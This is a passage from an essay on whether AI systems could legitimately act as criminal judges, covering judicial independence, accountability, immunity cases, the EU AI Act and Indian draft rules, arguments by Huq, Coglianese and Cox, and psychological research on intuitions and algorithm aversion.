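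This is an objection to the minister's power, and it would apply equally to human judges whom the minister could dismiss overnight. *Why a Human Court?* (Górski, 2023) finds that the European right to an independent court does not in principle exclude AI judges. Some scholars argue that an AI judge can never be independent of the people who programmed it and chose its data. Górski answers that education, background and prejudice "programme" human judges too. He takes independence to mean freedom from undue outside influence on a case, which technical safeguards might secure for an AI court. For example, an independent commission could hold the authorised version of the software and publish every change to it, and a statute could require two separately built systems to agree before anyone went to prison.

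Górski is less optimistic about AI in the judiciary's role as a check on the rest of the state. When a government becomes dysfunctional, judges sometimes have to interpret the law more boldly, and he thinks this takes a feeling for politics that AI lacks. Human judges can also refuse to cooperate with an unjust regime, though few have. Lothar Kreyssig is the only German judge known to have tried to stop the Nazi programme of killing disabled people, and the regime forced him to retire. But a government that depends on thousands of judges has to plan for some of them refusing. An AI court would refuse only if its training had led it to, and the government might have controlled that training.

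### Answering for a wrongful conviction

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues that debate about AI judges focuses too much on whether their decisions conform to the law. He thinks the rule of law also concerns how courts decide, including whether anyone can explain a decision and answer for it, and whether there is reciprocity between the judge and the person judged. He concludes that replacing a judge with AI has greater drawbacks than a comparison of outcomes suggests, but he does not rule out that AI could properly do so.

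Someone who is answerable for a conviction owes the defendant a response if it was wrong, and is open to blame if the response is inadequate. Suppose the AI court convicts a woman of a robbery she did not commit. When the error is discovered, the state can free her and pay her compensation. She may also want whoever disbelieved her to explain why, and to feel ashamed if the reason was bad. An AI court might produce an explanation, but it has no reputation or career to lose.

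A human court may not give her anyone to blame either. Jurors who listened carefully and believed a convincing liar did nothing wrong. If they were careless or prejudiced, she will probably never find out, because they deliberated in secret and nobody can make them justify their verdict. Chakravarti writes that a jury's decision "symbolizes willingness to bear accountability for imposing a punishment". Many jurors may feel this willingness, but the woman has no way to hold them accountable.

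The people who have to answer for wrongful convictions often did not decide the cases. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Having human judges and juries did not prevent these convictions. A public inquiry later questioned executives, lawyers and engineers, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute. People would also be responsible for an AI court, such as the minister who commissioned it and the officials who monitored its errors. The law could require one of them to explain each wrongful conviction in public and say what would change.

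That official could answer for the system but not for the verdict. She could explain why the AI court had misread the evidence, but it would be strange for her to apologise for disbelieving the woman, because she had never considered whether to believe the woman. This loss is real but probably small. An innocent defendant awaiting trial would prefer a 4% risk of conviction to a 1% risk only if they cared a great deal about having someone to blame.

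### Suing a judge over AI

American law already gives litigants little power to hold a judge personally liable. In a case described in *No Can Sue* (Yona, 2026), Mari Parlade, a family court judge in Nevada, denied five motions by T. Matthew Phillips as frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules required. Phillips said the motions had the heading, but not in capital letters, and he took this as proof that Parlade had relied entirely on AI without checking the result. He sued her in federal court, arguing that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act.

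Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, on 12 August 2026. Judges are immune from civil suits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless the judge clearly lacked all jurisdiction. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman 2026) quotes the test Navarro applied. A court asks whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity. Navarro held that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", even if AI had produced the whole ruling, as Phillips alleged.

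The decision does not establish whether Parlade used AI or whether a judge may lawfully do so, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes. Phillips was also a poor litigant to test the question. In an *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal suits Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful.

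A judge's immunity from civil suits depends on what kind of act she performed, not on how she reached her decision, so using AI does not affect it. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court granted immunity to a judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. Courts accept such results partly because a judge who feared lawsuits might favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue. Critics of AI courts want judges to be both independent and answerable, but these aims conflict, and American law gives priority to independence in civil suits.

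Judges still have to answer for their conduct in other ways. Phillips could have appealed or asked a higher court for a writ. In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge from office, partly because he had tossed a coin to decide which parent a child would visit at Christmas, and a judge who let AI decide everything might lose her post too. Prosecutors can also charge a judge with a crime. In 2025 they accused Hannah Dugan, a judge in Wisconsin, of helping a man evade immigration officers. Dugan claimed immunity, arguing that every act alleged was "part of a judge's job". *USA v. Hannah Dugan*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, discusses this claim. A magistrate judge saw no authority for extending civil immunity to criminal charges, according to All Rise News' *Judges don't have Trump-like criminal immunity, court finds*. The case went to trial that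 December, putting Dugan in the same position as the defendants she used to try, and an AI court could not be put in that position.

Judges may also have to account for AI errors that other people made. Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, issued opinions containing made-up citations after an intern and a law clerk had used AI. They withdrew the opinions, and both apologised after a senator wrote to them demanding answers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, holds more generally that ultimate responsibility for the use of AI always stays with "the flesh-and-blood judge".

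### Rules that reserve judgment for humans

Several legal systems have rules that reserve judgment for humans, or plan to introduce them. Most of these rules restrict what courts may do without giving defendants a right to a human judge. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against such a right.

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, but does not explicitly require the tribunal to be human. Górski thinks the best argument for a human judge comes from the word "fair". The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to examine each party's arguments and evidence properly, which Górski calls "due consideration". In 2023 he doubted that AI could do this in complicated cases, where each piece of evidence affects the meaning of the others. He also doubted that it could follow changing social attitudes, which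 a court must know to decide whether someone's criticism went beyond the generally accepted limits of exaggeration.

Górski restricts these doubts to AI "in its current state of development", and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. In the stipulated case, the AI court weighs evidence at least as well as a human court does. The requirement of due consideration would then exclude it only if considering an argument takes a human mind. The European court says judges must truly "hear" the parties, but it explains this as properly examining their submissions, which an AI court might be able to do.

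The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts AI systems that help a court interpret facts or apply the law in its high-risk category. Providers must design them so that a person can oversee them and override their output. The preamble says that AI may support judges but that final decisions must remain a human activity. This guides interpretation but is not binding, and the binding articles do not ban AI judges outright. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. A 2016 directive on data in criminal justice forbids purely automated decisions that seriously harm someone unless EU or national law authorises them. Any such law must at least give the person a right to human intervention, so a member state that let an AI court sentence the robber would have to give him that right.

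India's Supreme Court has proposed a stricter rule. Its draft regulations, published in June 2026, would forbid courts to use AI to reach judgments, pass sentences or decide whether a witness is credible. A human judicial officer would always have to make the final decision, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). The draft would also bar AI from predicting bail outcomes, as Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* (2026) reports. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026) adds that the draft prohibits scores for the risk of reoffending or fleeing. These bans would exclude tools that many American courts use in bail decisions, where the evidence that algorithms can outperform judges is strongest. The Supreme Court of India (2026) extended the deadline for comments to 15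 July, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft on 24 November.

Some American judges hold a similar view. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told *The Wall Street Journal* that he used AI to help with an election case. Quoting a senator, the court said that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not think that federal judges outsource that judgment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). The comment concerns both who may decide and whether the public sees the decision as legitimate.

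### A human who signs

A court can easily comply, at least formally, with a rule that a human must have the final say. A judge could glance at each verdict the AI court produced and sign it, which amounts to human-washing if the system is flawed. Her signature would help most with answerability, because the defendant could appeal against her judgment, a disciplinary body could investigate her and newspapers could criticise her.

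But a judge can fairly answer only for what she controlled. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. A judge who has three minutes for each case and a system known to be more accurate than she is has good reason to sign off on its decisions. It would be unfair to blame her for one of the four wrongful convictions, although people could reasonably ask why she agreed to work this way.

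Whether her signature meets the requirement of public authority depends on what the legislature authorised. If a statute allows her to adopt the AI court's verdicts, she is using her power as the public's representatives intended. If they gave her the power expecting her to judge each case herself, she has passed it to a system that nobody appointed. *Phillips v. Parlade* does not settle this question, because the court decided only that a litigant could not sue. Her signature also does not protect independence, since a judge who signs everything would sign the verdicts of a system that a minister had altered.

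Her signature does the least to satisfy the demand for equality. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want the robber to be judged by someone who could one day be a defendant, and although she could be one, she has not judged him.

A judge would meet all three demands much better if she reheard every AI court conviction and freed anyone she would have acquitted. This amounts to requiring both courts to convict, so more guilty people would probably go free than under the human court alone. Someone who thinks only an answerable equal may send a person to prison could reasonably accept this, because no innocent defendant would be worse off than under the AI court alone. However, some of those freed might commit further crimes.

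## Whether defendants are owed more than a better decision

Critics of AI courts appeal to many values, including accuracy, respect for the defendant and giving reasons. Supporters often reply to all of them that if a value matters, engineers should build a machine that satisfies it, and the court should then use either the machine or a human, whichever decides better. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument. If the argument works, every objection of principle to AI courts becomes an objection only to current technology.

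### The argument and its premises

The fullest version comes from Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who asks in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) what could justify such a right. He first notes that people choose a system's goals and training data and then test it, so human judgment shapes every machine decision. Someone who demands a human decision must therefore want human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has dealt with the individual. In the robber's case, someone would have to consider what the robber did, not just design a system that tries robbers.

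The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A defendant's claim to a human judge must rest on some value, such as accuracy, equality or dignity.
2. Each of these values requires only that a decision, or the procedure behind it, have certain qualities.
3. A machine could supply those qualities, and a human judge may fail to.
4. So the defendant has a claim to whichever procedure supplies them better, and no separate claim to a human.

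The second premise is the most doubtful, because people sometimes owe each other things that no substitute can provide. A father who has promised to watch his daughter's school play does not keep his promise by sending a more attentive stranger. Similarly, a court may owe the robber the attention of another human being. To find out, we have to look at the values one at a time.

### Accuracy, second looks and state power

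Huq examines four kinds of justification for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. Accuracy gives the least support. American law promises defendants a process that keeps the risk of error low rather than a correct verdict, and machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks that both can do. He gives more weight to the worry that a machine's errors might fall mainly on one race or sex. But except in special cases, nobody can equalise all the usual measures of error between groups at once, and this limit applies to human judges as much as to machines.

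A second justification is that people need a chance to give reasons to someone who will listen. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that reviewers make mistakes as well as correct them. He imagines another applicant, Elizabeth Taylor, whom the machine rightly refuses but who deceives the reviewer on appeal. Several studies have found that predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk tool. Huq also points out that differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. This suggests that sentencing became less consistent, but it doesn't show whether it became less accurate.

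Criminal courts also treat some errors as worse than others. The judge described earlier rehears the AI court's 574 convictions and can only acquit. If she erred as often as the human court, and independently of the AI, she would free nearly all of the four innocent people and about 46 guilty ones, or roughly twelve guilty people for each innocent one. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The review would narrowly fail by his ratio, but someone who set the ratio at twenty would want it. Counting errors cannot settle which ratio is right. Still, this argument for human review rests on the review's results, so a supporter of the Better Decision Argument could accept it.

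The third justification is that perhaps the state must have reasons for what it does to people and must treat them as individuals. Huq observes that the state often gives no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed it. This is only a partial answer, because a designer may have had a good reason for punishing armed robbers more heavily, but a robber who carried a toy gun wants to know why the rule applies to him. On individual treatment, Huq largely follows Enoch and colleagues' argument about deterrence, but notes that machines need not rely only on statistics about other people.

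Lastly, Huq considers effects on society as a whole. Replacing people with machines makes it cheaper for a state to use its power, concentrates that power and may slow the development of the law. He shares some of these concerns, but doubts that individuals could correct an imbalance of power by each asking for a human decision-maker. Audits, or breaking up the concentrated power, would do more. That seems right, but it shows only that an individual right is the wrong remedy. The risk that a government could secretly alter a single national AI court remains a reason not to build one, even if no defendant has a personal right against it. A reason of this kind is enough to support the intuition against AI courts.

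### Dignity and the chance to take part

Participation is harder to fit into the argument, because a defendant may want to be heard even if nothing he says will change the result. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal philosopher Fuller (1978) made participation the defining feature of a court. A court guarantees the parties an opportunity to present evidence and reasoned arguments, whereas a judge at an agricultural show may let a farmer argue for his bull but doesn't have to. This is why we condemn a judge who sleeps through the lawyers' speeches, but not a voter who dozes off during a political broadcast. For the same reason, a court's decision has to be rationally defensible, since otherwise the chance to argue would be meaningless.

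An AI court could apparently satisfy this account, as long as it received the robber's evidence and arguments and they could change its decision. Fuller mentions the logician Gottlob Frege's point that "I accuse" implies a person who hears the accusation, but he uses it as an analogy and doesn't argue that only a human could fill that role.

Fuller's account causes more trouble for one way of making sentences consistent, which is to adjust each one continually against the others. He thought courts unsuited to "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the answer affects all the others. His example was a wealthy woman who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares, where the museum that got the Renoir might then care less about getting the Cézanne. Sentencing could become a problem of this sort if an AI court kept adjusting the robber's term against those of ten thousand other offenders.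 His lawyer could argue about his robbery but not about ten thousand other crimes, so the hearing would give him little say in his sentence. The court could avoid this by fixing its scale of punishments in advance and hearing him on where his crime falls on that scale.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron connects hearings with dignity, which he understands as a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. In his view, applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house, because a person has a point of view that the court must attend to. An AI court can do this, perhaps more patiently than a judge with forty cases that day, if attending means finding out what the robber thinks and answering it. But if somebody must grasp what it is like to be in his position, an AI court may be unable to, and more accurate verdicts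 would not make up for that. This last reading is the best reason to reject the second premise, though a hurried or indifferent human judge also fails the standard it sets.

In a related argument, the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan holds that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on letting him take part as a responsible equal. Huq admits that he may have no complete answer to this and says only that he does not find it compelling. But Allan's argument requires that the defendant take part, and we would need a further argument to show that he can do so only before a human.

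Huq argues that being judged by a person can itself be undignified. Standing before a powerful stranger who airs your faults and quickly ranks you can be humiliating, and the stranger may dislike you. People who confide in Woebot, an automated therapist, find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Not feeling judged is a real advantage for someone applying for welfare, but a doubtful one at sentencing, because anyone who agrees with Duff that a court should call offenders to account wants them to feel judged.

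Huq also rejects an appeal to mercy, arguing that nobody has a right to it. But a prisoner may have no right to parole and still have a right to a hearing at which a board could grant it. The robber could likewise claim a right to a court that can show mercy. An AI court might be able to shorten a sentence out of mercy, though, unless mercy has to come from someone who feels compassion.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

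Huq tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. He means a decision from a system that avoids flawed training data, meets the industry's usual standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense of calibration, in which about 30% of the people a tool rates as a 30% risk go on to offend. On this view, when a machine wrongs Catherine Taylor, the state owes people like her a better machine.

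Huq did not extend this right to the whole of a criminal case. In 2020 he thought machines were suitable for predictions that officials make in large numbers, such as in bail cases, but unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, including many made at trial. He was therefore not defending the court in the stipulated case. But Cox argues that this exception for ethical decisions depended on technical limits, and that it looks fragile now that language models can produce moral argument. Without the exception, the Better Decision Argument would apply to verdicts and sentences too.

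Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had already restated the conclusion more broadly in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. If machines do better in the respects that matter, that is at least an initial case against a right to an inferior human decision. He even expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used this service are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about criminal courts, since an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere. But an innocent defendant in the stipulated case would have an excellent reason to demand a machine decision.

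### Not knowing what "better" means

Cox replies that a right to a better decision is of little use when nobody knows which decision would be better. This is normative uncertainty, which left Judge Mann tossing a coin although he knew all the facts. It differs from disagreement because a judge sitting alone can have it. It also differs from the engineers' problem of getting a machine to do what they want. In a children's programme, some children tell Daddy Robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and he puts them in the bin. They knew what they wanted but expressed it badly. A legislature that is unsure how far youth should reduce a robber's sentence would still be unsure if it had a perfectly obedient machine.

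Engineers and lawmakers may think they should just choose the most plausible theory and build it in. Cox argues that this is irrational, partly because it ignores how bad a mistake would be if the theory were wrong. Suppose a judge has to give a nineteen-year-old robber a long or a short sentence. She gives 60% credence to a theory on which courts should punish all adult robbers alike, which slightly favours the long sentence. She gives 40% to a theory on which his immaturity makes him much less blameworthy, so that a long sentence would be a grave injustice. With made-up scores for how good each outcome is, her choice looks like this:

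| | First theory (60%) | Second theory (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sentence | 10 | −50 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14 |
| Short sentence | 8 | 10 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8 |

She chooses the long sentence if she simply follows the theory she thinks is more likely, but if she weighs the stakes she chooses the short one, which risks losing two points to avoid a possible loss of sixty. She doesn't need to know exactly how confident she is in each theory, because the short sentence has the higher expected score unless she is at least about 97% sure of the first theory.

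The calculation assumes that a point is worth the same on both theories. If a point on the first theory mattered more than twenty times as much as a point on the second, the calculation would favour the long sentence. The theories may give no way to convert points on one into points on the other, and some may rank outcomes without scoring them. Cox acknowledges this problem and says nobody has a general solution. Some philosophers have therefore defended following one's favourite theory, though Johan Gustafsson, who once defended that approach, has since published second thoughts about it.

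In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) sets out another objection to choosing one theory, and this one needs no exchange rate. Suppose the first theory permits either four or five years for a robbery, and the second permits only four. Four years is then right whichever theory is true, but five is wrong if the second is true. Four therefore "dominates" five, meaning that it is at least as good on every theory and better on one. Yet a judge who follows only the first theory might choose five years, even if she is just 51% sure of that theory, and so might a machine programmed with it alone.

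The philosopher Brian Weatherson has argued that such caution leads to contradiction, because the judge believes that five years is probably permissible and then concludes that she must not impose it. Cox answers that "must" can refer either to what the law requires or to what is rational. The law may well permit five years, but a judge who is unsure would be irrational to take the risk when four years is certainly allowed.

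### Settling the question once or case by case

Cox concludes that the debate should focus less on whether humans or machines decide better and more on how much to decide at once, which Cox calls the scope of choice. A legislature could settle in code how much youth matters for every future robber, or leave the question to be decided case by case. Drivers need broad rules, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to think. Courts have more time, and part of their purpose is to confront hard cases. A new case can also reveal a doubt nobody had noticed. Cox therefore sees reasons for a narrow scope in court, but offers no general method for choosing the scope.

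The scope of choice can affect the result even when nobody changes their mind. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager showed this for courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man committed robbery, which requires both taking property and using force:

| | Did he take the money? | Did he use force? | Did he commit robbery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
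| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The judges convict the defendant if they vote on each issue but acquit him if they vote on the outcome, so a choice that seems merely procedural determines whether he goes to prison.

Deciding case by case can also lead to unequal treatment. A judge who becomes more confident in the second theory over the summer will give similar young robbers long sentences in May and short ones in October. Code would treat them alike, though it might treat them all wrongly. A decision with a broader scope therefore makes treatment more equal but leaves less chance to learn from new cases.

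### Machines that allow for doubt

These objections apply to a machine with one fixed theory, but engineers could build one that takes several theories into account. The calculation in the young robber's case is easy to program. A system that used it would give him a short sentence and could give a long one to a robber for whom the stakes were different. Programmers would choose the method in advance, but the sentence would still depend on the case.

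Computer scientists have moved in this direction for separate reasons. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, recommend machines that try to achieve human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. In research on "assistance games", such machines act cautiously and ask people questions. Cox concedes that such a machine might suit adjudication, but only if it worked in conversation with humans. For example, an AI court might decide routine cases but refer a young robber's case to a judge when plausible theories supported different sentences.

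One difficulty is that these machines usually infer objectives from people's choices, and people do not always choose what is right. A system that learned from decades of harsh sentences could assign a high probability to harshness being correct. Another is that somebody has to set the 60% and 40% credences. Cox thinks machines cannot make normative choices, though language models might help judges map their views and notice conflicts between principles. If that is right, a legislature or an expert panel would have to set the credences. They might set them badly, but at least the public could dispute the figures.

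The reply favours human courts only if human judges handle this uncertainty well. Cox suggests that wise judges do, but not all judges are wise. Suppose six judges in ten are certain of the first theory and always give long sentences, while the other four are certain of the second and give short ones. If 60% and 40% are the right credences, these judges' sentences have an average expected score of −4.9, better than the −14 of a machine that always follows the likelier theory but worse than the 8.8 of a machine that weighs the stakes. The objection is therefore to fixed objectives and to misplaced certainty, which human judges can have as well.

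It also has little force against the AI court's verdicts, unless one holds that a human verdict matters in itself, however good the alternative. The AI court makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so its record is better than the human court's however one weighs wrongful acquittals against wrongful convictions.

### What a human judge would be worth

Suppose a theory of that kind is true, and an AI court wrongs every defendant in some way that better decisions cannot repair. A human court trying 1,000 defendants would spare them this wrong, but it would convict twelve more innocent people than the AI court. If each served four years, like the robber, they would spend 48 years in prison in total, or about two and a half weeks per defendant tried. Anyone who would still keep the human court has to think that lacking a human judge is, on average, at least as bad for a defendant as two and a half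 weeks of wrongful imprisonment. Someone only 30% confident in the theory would have to think that, if it is true, lacking a human judge is at least as bad as eight weeks of it. Both figures are too low, because they leave out the disgrace of a wrongful conviction and the 18 additional guilty people who would go free.

Some people might accept that trade-off, but averages don't show how unevenly the burden falls. T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because many small losses do not add up to a reason for leaving one person in agony. If having no human judge is a small loss, then by the same reasoning we should protect the twelve, no matter how many defendants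 would have liked a human judge. A defender of the human court therefore has to show that having no human judge is a grave loss for each defendant.

Defenders can point out that the law already lets innocent people stay in prison for the sake of other values. Alton Logan spent 26 years in prison in Illinois for a murder that another man, Andrew Wilson, had admitted to his own lawyers. The lawyers believed their duty of confidentiality forbade them to speak, and revealed the confession only after Wilson died in 2007. But confidentiality is partly a way of reaching accurate verdicts, because it lets innocent people speak freely to their lawyers. Huq notes that the reasonable doubt standard also tolerates some wrongful convictions. Eliminating them would mean acquitting far more guilty people, a tradeoff that the AI court does not require.

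A legislature could avoid much of the conflict by letting each defendant choose between a human judge and an algorithm. A 2022 White House blueprint that Coglianese quotes in The Regulatory Review proposed that people be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". Defendants who valued a human judge would then accept the extra risk only for themselves. But guilty defendants have a better chance of acquittal before a human court, so choosing one would look like an admission. The law would have to forbid the court from treating the choice as evidence of guilt, much as American law forbids jurors from treating a defendant's silence at trial that way.

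This solution assumes that courts provide a human judge for the defendant's benefit. If courts owe human judgment to victims, or to citizens who want to govern themselves, the defendant cannot waive it for them. Those people would then have to explain to an innocent defendant who wanted the AI court why she should face four times the risk of conviction for their sake.

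## Whether the intuition is a bias, and how to find out

Someone might read every argument for keeping human courts, decide that none of them justifies twelve extra wrongful convictions in a thousand trials, and still feel it would be wrong to let an AI court convict the robber. Her feeling could be a sign that the arguments are incomplete, or it could come from a dislike of machines that has nothing to do with justice. Finding out which is partly a philosophical question about when a feeling counts as evidence, and partly a matter for experiments.

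### What an intuition can prove

Moral philosophers often treat intuitions as evidence. People who object to convicting one of Nesson's 25 prisoners at random almost always react to the case first and then look for a theory that explains their reaction. In Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, we start with our judgments about particular cases, look for principles that fit them, and revise whichever seems weaker when they conflict. A firm judgment about a case can therefore be a reason to reject the principle that courts should simply minimise errors. Rawls excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain, so a barrister who expects AI to take her work should be wary of her own opposition to it.

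The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if something seems true to a person, that alone gives her some justification for believing it, as long as she has no reason to distrust the appearance. For example, a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who has learned how water refracts light, but the appearance no longer gives her a reason to think it is bent. If Huemer is right, the intuition that AI courts are illegitimate gives people some justification for believing it, and a critic has to show that something is distorting the intuition.

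An argument that the intuition is a bias is what philosophers call a debunking argument. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in debates about colour, mathematics, religion and much else. They all move from a claim about what explains people's beliefs to a negative assessment of those beliefs. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines those that trace moral beliefs to evolution. They have two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not respond to whether such beliefs are true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, at least if the person has no other grounds for it. If people object to AI courts only because films have taught them to fear robots, the causal premise is true, and the epistemic premise probably is too, since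 screenwriters choose villains to entertain.

Kahane points out two difficulties with debunking arguments. First, they assume that moral truth does not depend on people's attitudes. If a court's right to decide depended partly on whether the public accepts it, public hostility to AI courts could not be dismissed in the usual way as unconnected to the truth, because it would help make the objection true. Second, they can discredit more than intended. Someone who dismisses the intuition because evolution shaped it must also dismiss the horror of convicting innocent people, which evolution presumably shaped too and which is the main reason for wanting the AI court. A debunker therefore needs an explanation that undermines only the intuition against AI courts.

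### Julie and Mark

Psychologists have had a very similar dispute about incest. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told 31 American students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first 20% of the students said this was all right. An interviewer answered objections by pointing out that no harm had been done, but the figure rose only to 32%. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and attributed it to a flash of revulsion. A person who runs out of reasons for objecting to AI courts can look dumbfounded in the same way.

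Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had never believed the story. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable its parts were from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nobody would face bad consequences.

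They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their mind, but the average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet when the researchers asked whether they could believe the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Most of those then questioned about the inconsistency said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

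Some students gave up reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, which could be true even if nobody gets hurt, but seven of them later said that they had no strong reason. Similarly, a woman who objects that a machine cannot condemn the robber may eventually fall silent if an interviewer keeps replying that the AI court makes fewer mistakes, even though that reply does not address her objection.

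In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53, only 14 believed both that the story was harmless and that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had disapproved, and in interviews only one kept his view while admitting it was inconsistent. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, but 39 of those students had a reason to disapprove and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. Among the other 14 the rate was one in 14, and with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third.

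The students' disapproval may also have caused their disbelief. Royzman and colleagues accept that people who think an act is wrong tend to infer that it does harm. McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that it guided someone's judgment. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* caution that the original study is unpublished, and describe a later experiment in which a distracting task made people more dumbfounded without changing their judgments. This suggests that the judgments did not depend on being able to produce reasons at that moment, though people may still have had some. To find out whether the intuition about AI courts is baseless, researchers therefore need to check whether people believe what they read about the court, and whether changing that belief changes their judgment.

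### Doubts about accuracy

Many people in the experiments about John Smith seem to have doubted the algorithm's accuracy, and seeing a track record may not remove such doubts. Mok and colleagues showed people ten predictions about whether a borrower would repay a loan, and after each one revealed whether it had been right. Some people read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. Both made four mistakes, but people rated the model's overall accuracy about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the analyst's.

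It can be reasonable to doubt a machine. Companies exaggerate what their products can do, and someone who hears that a system is 99% accurate has good reason to ask who measured it. But these doubts don't apply when we stipulate that the algorithm is more accurate and consistent than human judges.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray tested the effect of track records with a medical story. A car has hit a child, and an operation might save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him. Participants chose whether a doctor or a computer should decide whether to operate. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose it. So most people preferred a human when success rates were equal but gave up that preference for a large gain, as someone would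 if their objection to the computer carried some weight but could be outweighed. If the 28% who still chose the doctor believed the figures, they were accepting 20 more bad outcomes in every hundred decisions.

In another version, each person read about only the doctor or only the computer, and rated how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide. The computer's ratings were no higher when it succeeded 95% of the time than when it succeeded 75% of the time, and the doctor's success rate made no difference to the doctor's ratings either. Ratings of this kind therefore seem to be a poor measure of how much people care about accuracy. Many studies of AI judges use them, so a study in which people choose between two courts might find much less opposition.

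### Preferring what already exists

People may also prefer human judges because courts have always had them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Given six combinations of reliability and price, 60% of the customers with a reliable supply chose to keep what they had, and so did 58% of those with an unreliable one. Only about 6% of each group chose what the other group had. The two groups might have had different needs, but Bostrom and Ord cite many other studies that suggest the same bias.

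Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test for people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences. They ask such a person whether lowering it would be bad too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The test works because a quantity can take many values, and few of them are likely to be better than the values on either side.

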